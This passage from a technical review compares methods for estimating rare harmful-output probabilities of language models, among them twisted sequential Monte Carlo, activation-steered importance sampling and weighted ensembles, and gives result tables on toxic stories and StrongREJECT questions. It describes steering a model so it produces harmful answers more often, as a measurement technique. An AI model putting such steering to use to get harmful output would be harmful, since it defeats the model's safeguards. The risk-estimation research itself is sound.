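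The twist is hard to learn when failures are rare. At p = 10⁻⁵, about 90 percent of batches of 10,000 direct samples contain no failures to train it on. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, reduce this problem by repeatedly retraining the base model to bring it closer to the target.

In August 2026, Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng proposed another solution, Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, which uses levels, as splitting does. According to *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), it trains the twist on samples with progressively higher classifier scores. If one answer in ten reaches the first level, 10,000 samples contain about 1,000 examples to train on. A twist trained on these makes higher scores more common, which provides examples for the next level.

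Unlike in ordinary splitting, the levels here guide the training of the twist. If the twist stays fixed during a separate final run, badly chosen levels can increase the variance of the estimate but cannot bias it. However, the method needs a score with intermediate values, because a yes-or-no label has no easier level to start from. Xun and colleagues left the method out of their benchmark for this reason, arguing that most unwanted behaviors either occur or don't, and that a useful intermediate score must be designed carefully for each behavior.

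### Sampling from an altered model

Angell and colleagues alter the target model so that it fails more often and draw independent answers from the altered model, without using levels or moves. They correct for the change with importance weights, as the importance samplers for prompts do. The weight of a harmful answer x is p(x)/q(x), its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the altered one. They alter the model by activation steering. They compute its average internal activations on harmful examples and on harmless ones, then add a multiple of the difference to its activations while it generates.

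The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the target model can. To ensure this, Angell and colleagues can mix some of the target model's token probabilities into the altered ones. They can also switch back to the target model after the first few tokens. From that point on, p and q are equal, so later tokens don't affect the weight.

Switching can greatly reduce the variance. Suppose the logarithm of p/q varies independently at each token with a standard deviation of 0.3, and its total is approximately normal. The relative variance of the weights is then about 7 × 10⁷ if 200 tokens are altered, but about 5 if only the first 20 are. A search on a tenth of the questions selects the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point.

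Angell and colleagues compared the estimates with 10,000 direct samples per question on five models and reported similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For a probability of about 10⁻⁴, 500 samples were enough. They left out questions for which direct sampling found no failures, so the comparison provides little evidence about rarer events. They also estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one question, which is too small to confirm with any feasible number of direct samples.

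The samples are independent, so they don't share ancestors. The method works with a yes-or-no judge but requires access to the model's weights. Its main danger is that the altered model may almost never produce a kind of failure that the target model produces occasionally. A run would then usually miss that failure and return an estimate that is too low, without any sign of trouble.

### A comparison on toxic stories

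Liu and colleagues compared the weighted ensemble with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and with Angell and colleagues' method. In the first test, TinyStories-33M continued a story about a girl who finds a strange cabinet, and a classifier decided whether the continuation was toxic. Each method could use up to 14,336 samples. The reference probability of a toxic continuation was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

The table shows the average and standard deviation over repeated runs. The gain is the variance of direct sampling divided by the variance of the method. Liu and colleagues report gains only for the weighted ensemble. The gains for the other two methods and the row for direct sampling follow from the same formula.

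| Method | Estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs that returned zero | Toxic share of samples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 ± 7.00 | 91% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score | 1.86 ± 4.79 | 6% | 97% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, hidden states, then score | 1.29 ± 2.00 | 3% | 77% | 2.16 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 ± 4.31 | 12.5% | 45% | 0.47 |
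| Altered model | 1.67 ± 3.72 | 11% | 45% | 0.62 |
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 1.24 ± 2.94 | 84% | 0.001% | 1 |

Only the version that starts with hidden states had lower variance than direct sampling, by a modest factor of 2.16. Liu and colleagues tried several kinds of hidden states, and another in the same table had a gain of only 1.01, so the 2.16 is partly a result of picking the best version afterwards. A few large estimates can also dominate a variance measured over about 40 runs.

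In the table, weighted ensemble compares better with direct sampling if the aim is a rough estimate from a single run. Direct sampling would return zero in 84 percent of runs, while the best weighted ensemble did so in 3 percent. Its nonzero estimates are still imprecise, since the standard deviation is about one and a half times the average.

Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by how close their averages came to the reference, but the data can't support this ranking. The reference has a standard error of 28 percent because only 13 of about a million direct samples were toxic stories. The best method's average has a standard error of about 25 percent.

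A high share of failures among the samples can mislead. In the version that used only the toxicity score, 97 percent of the final samples were toxic, yet the variance was higher than that of direct sampling. Copies of the same unfinished story share its beginning and often its outcome, so hundreds of toxic endings may come from only a few early stories. Liu and colleagues report an effective sample size of about 750 for these runs, but this measure evidently doesn't account for shared ancestors. With 750 independent failures of equal weight, the error would be about 4 percent, whereas the estimates varied by more than 250 percent.

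Random bins gave the worst result, although they provably cause no bias. Given its large error, the average of 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ is consistent with the reference. But nine runs in ten returned zero, so a user would learn almost nothing from a single run.

### Harmful answers from a larger model

The second test used Llama 3.1 8B and questions from StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Angell and colleagues also used. Each method used 1,024 samples, and the reference came from 10,000 direct samples. The table shows averages and standard deviations over five runs, in percent. The last column shows the standard deviation that direct sampling would have with 1,024 samples.

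| Category | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Altered model | Weighted ensemble, score | Weighted ensemble, hidden states, then score | Direct sampling, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59 | 1.18 ± 0.54 | 1.79 ± 0.63 | 1.77 ± 0.41 | 2.23 ± 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79 | 0.79 ± 0.42 | 2.13 ± 0.72 | 2.06 ± 1.18 | 3.19 ± 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25 | 0 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.16 |

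The weighted ensemble with hidden states came closest to the reference in all three categories, but in the first two, direct sampling would have been at least as precise. Failures in those two categories are common enough for direct sampling to count, and they were hardly more common in the method's samples. For hate and harassment, 2.33 percent of its samples were harmful, compared with 3.79 percent under direct sampling. For illegal goods, its standard deviation was less than half that of direct sampling, but this result comes from only five runs.

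All four methods gave averages below the reference in the first two categories, although their estimates should be unbiased. This looks like the apparent bias that Bréhier and colleagues described, where most runs give estimates that are too low, and the rare high estimates that would balance them are missing. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo returned zero in all five runs on illegal goods, whereas 1,024 direct samples would contain at least one failure 92 percent of the time. With such a small budget, there may have been too few failures to learn a useful twist.

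An advantage of the weighted ensemble is that its samples can be reused for a different event. On another toxic-story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after the run, which made the event about seven times as likely. When they reused the samples, the estimates from twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the altered model were about 60 percent too low, because these methods had concentrated on the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones. The estimates from the weighted ensemble with hidden states stayed within about 2 percent of the reference. On this prompt, the toxicity score alone also worked well for the original event, so hidden states are not always necessary.

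### Learning from yes-or-no labels

Xun and colleagues tested samplers rather than probability estimates. They drew 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B and used simple text patterns to find behaviors such as profanity or switching language. This gave them true samples of behaviors with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. Each method had to produce a sampler whose outputs showed the behavior at least 10 percent of the time, and they measured how closely the outputs that did so matched the true samples.

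With small budgets, the methods that train a model, including contrastive twist learning, mostly failed to reach 10 percent. With larger budgets, almost all the earlier training methods did worse than fine-tuning the model on failures found by direct sampling. The one exception scored slightly better on one of the two measures, but the difference was within the margin of error. Prompting and steering used less compute, but they stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs and remained far from the true distribution.

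Fine-tuning on real failures can't reduce the computation needed for the first estimate, because finding 100 failures by direct sampling already measures their probability to within 10 percent. It may still be useful for studying what the failures look like. The results also suggest that levels could matter for learned samplers, since most of the failed runs were on the rarest tasks, which had few examples to learn from.

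### Failures decided too early or too late

How well any method that copies unfinished text works depends on when the outcome is decided. Suppose a harmful answer requires the model to begin by agreeing to help, which it does once in 10,000 answers. With 1,000 unfinished answers, the chance that none begins this way is about 90 percent. If none does, copying can't help at the first checkpoint, because there is nothing promising to copy. Angell and colleagues' method handles this case well because it alters the first tokens directly.

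At the other extreme, a failure may depend on a single unlikely word near the end that is about equally likely after any beginning. All unfinished answers then have nearly the same ψ, so even a perfect reaction coordinate could not separate them. The weighted ensemble works best between these extremes, when an answer approaches failure through several stages, each fairly likely after the one before.

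Liu and colleagues estimated how much each checkpoint contributed to the variance. On the story about the cabinet, most checkpoints contributed less in the hidden-state versions than in the version that used the toxicity score. This is evidence that the hidden states contained some information about the ending that the score did not yet reflect. Before a full run, users can check this the way they would measure particles' unequal prospects, by having the model complete each of a few dozen unfinished answers many times. If the event is very rare, they would need to make the comparison on an easier event, such as reaching an intermediate score.

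### What remains open for random prompts

These experiments all fix the prompt, so they don't solve the random-prompt problem that Wu and Hilton posed. In principle, an algorithm could build a random prompt one token at a time and copy unfinished prompts instead of editing finished ones. The estimate would be unbiased by the same argument, but copying would help only if the beginning of a prompt predicted whether the whole prompt would cause a failure.

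Resampling text during generation may not help. In the earlier example, a failure requires the last two of ten uniformly random tokens to match. After nine tokens, every unfinished prompt has the same 1 in 48,262 chance of a match, so copying some of them instead of others achieves nothing. Transition path sampling doesn't help either. With independent tokens, generating a new ending redraws several positions, which is usually a larger change than replacing one token.

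Xun and colleagues note that when a language model simulates the user, its prompt and the target model's answer can be treated as one random text. An algorithm could then cut or copy that text anywhere, including inside the prompt, and let the two models continue it. The resulting probability would apply to the simulated users, and it would match the rate among real users only if the simulation were accurate where failures occur. Xun and colleagues' benchmark does not test this approach because all its tasks have fixed prompts.

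Another approach is to draw many prompts, estimate the failure probability for each, and average the results. This works when the risk is spread over many prompts. But if one prompt in a million always causes a failure and the others never do, a sample of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly contain none that fail, and the average will then be zero even if every estimate is exact.
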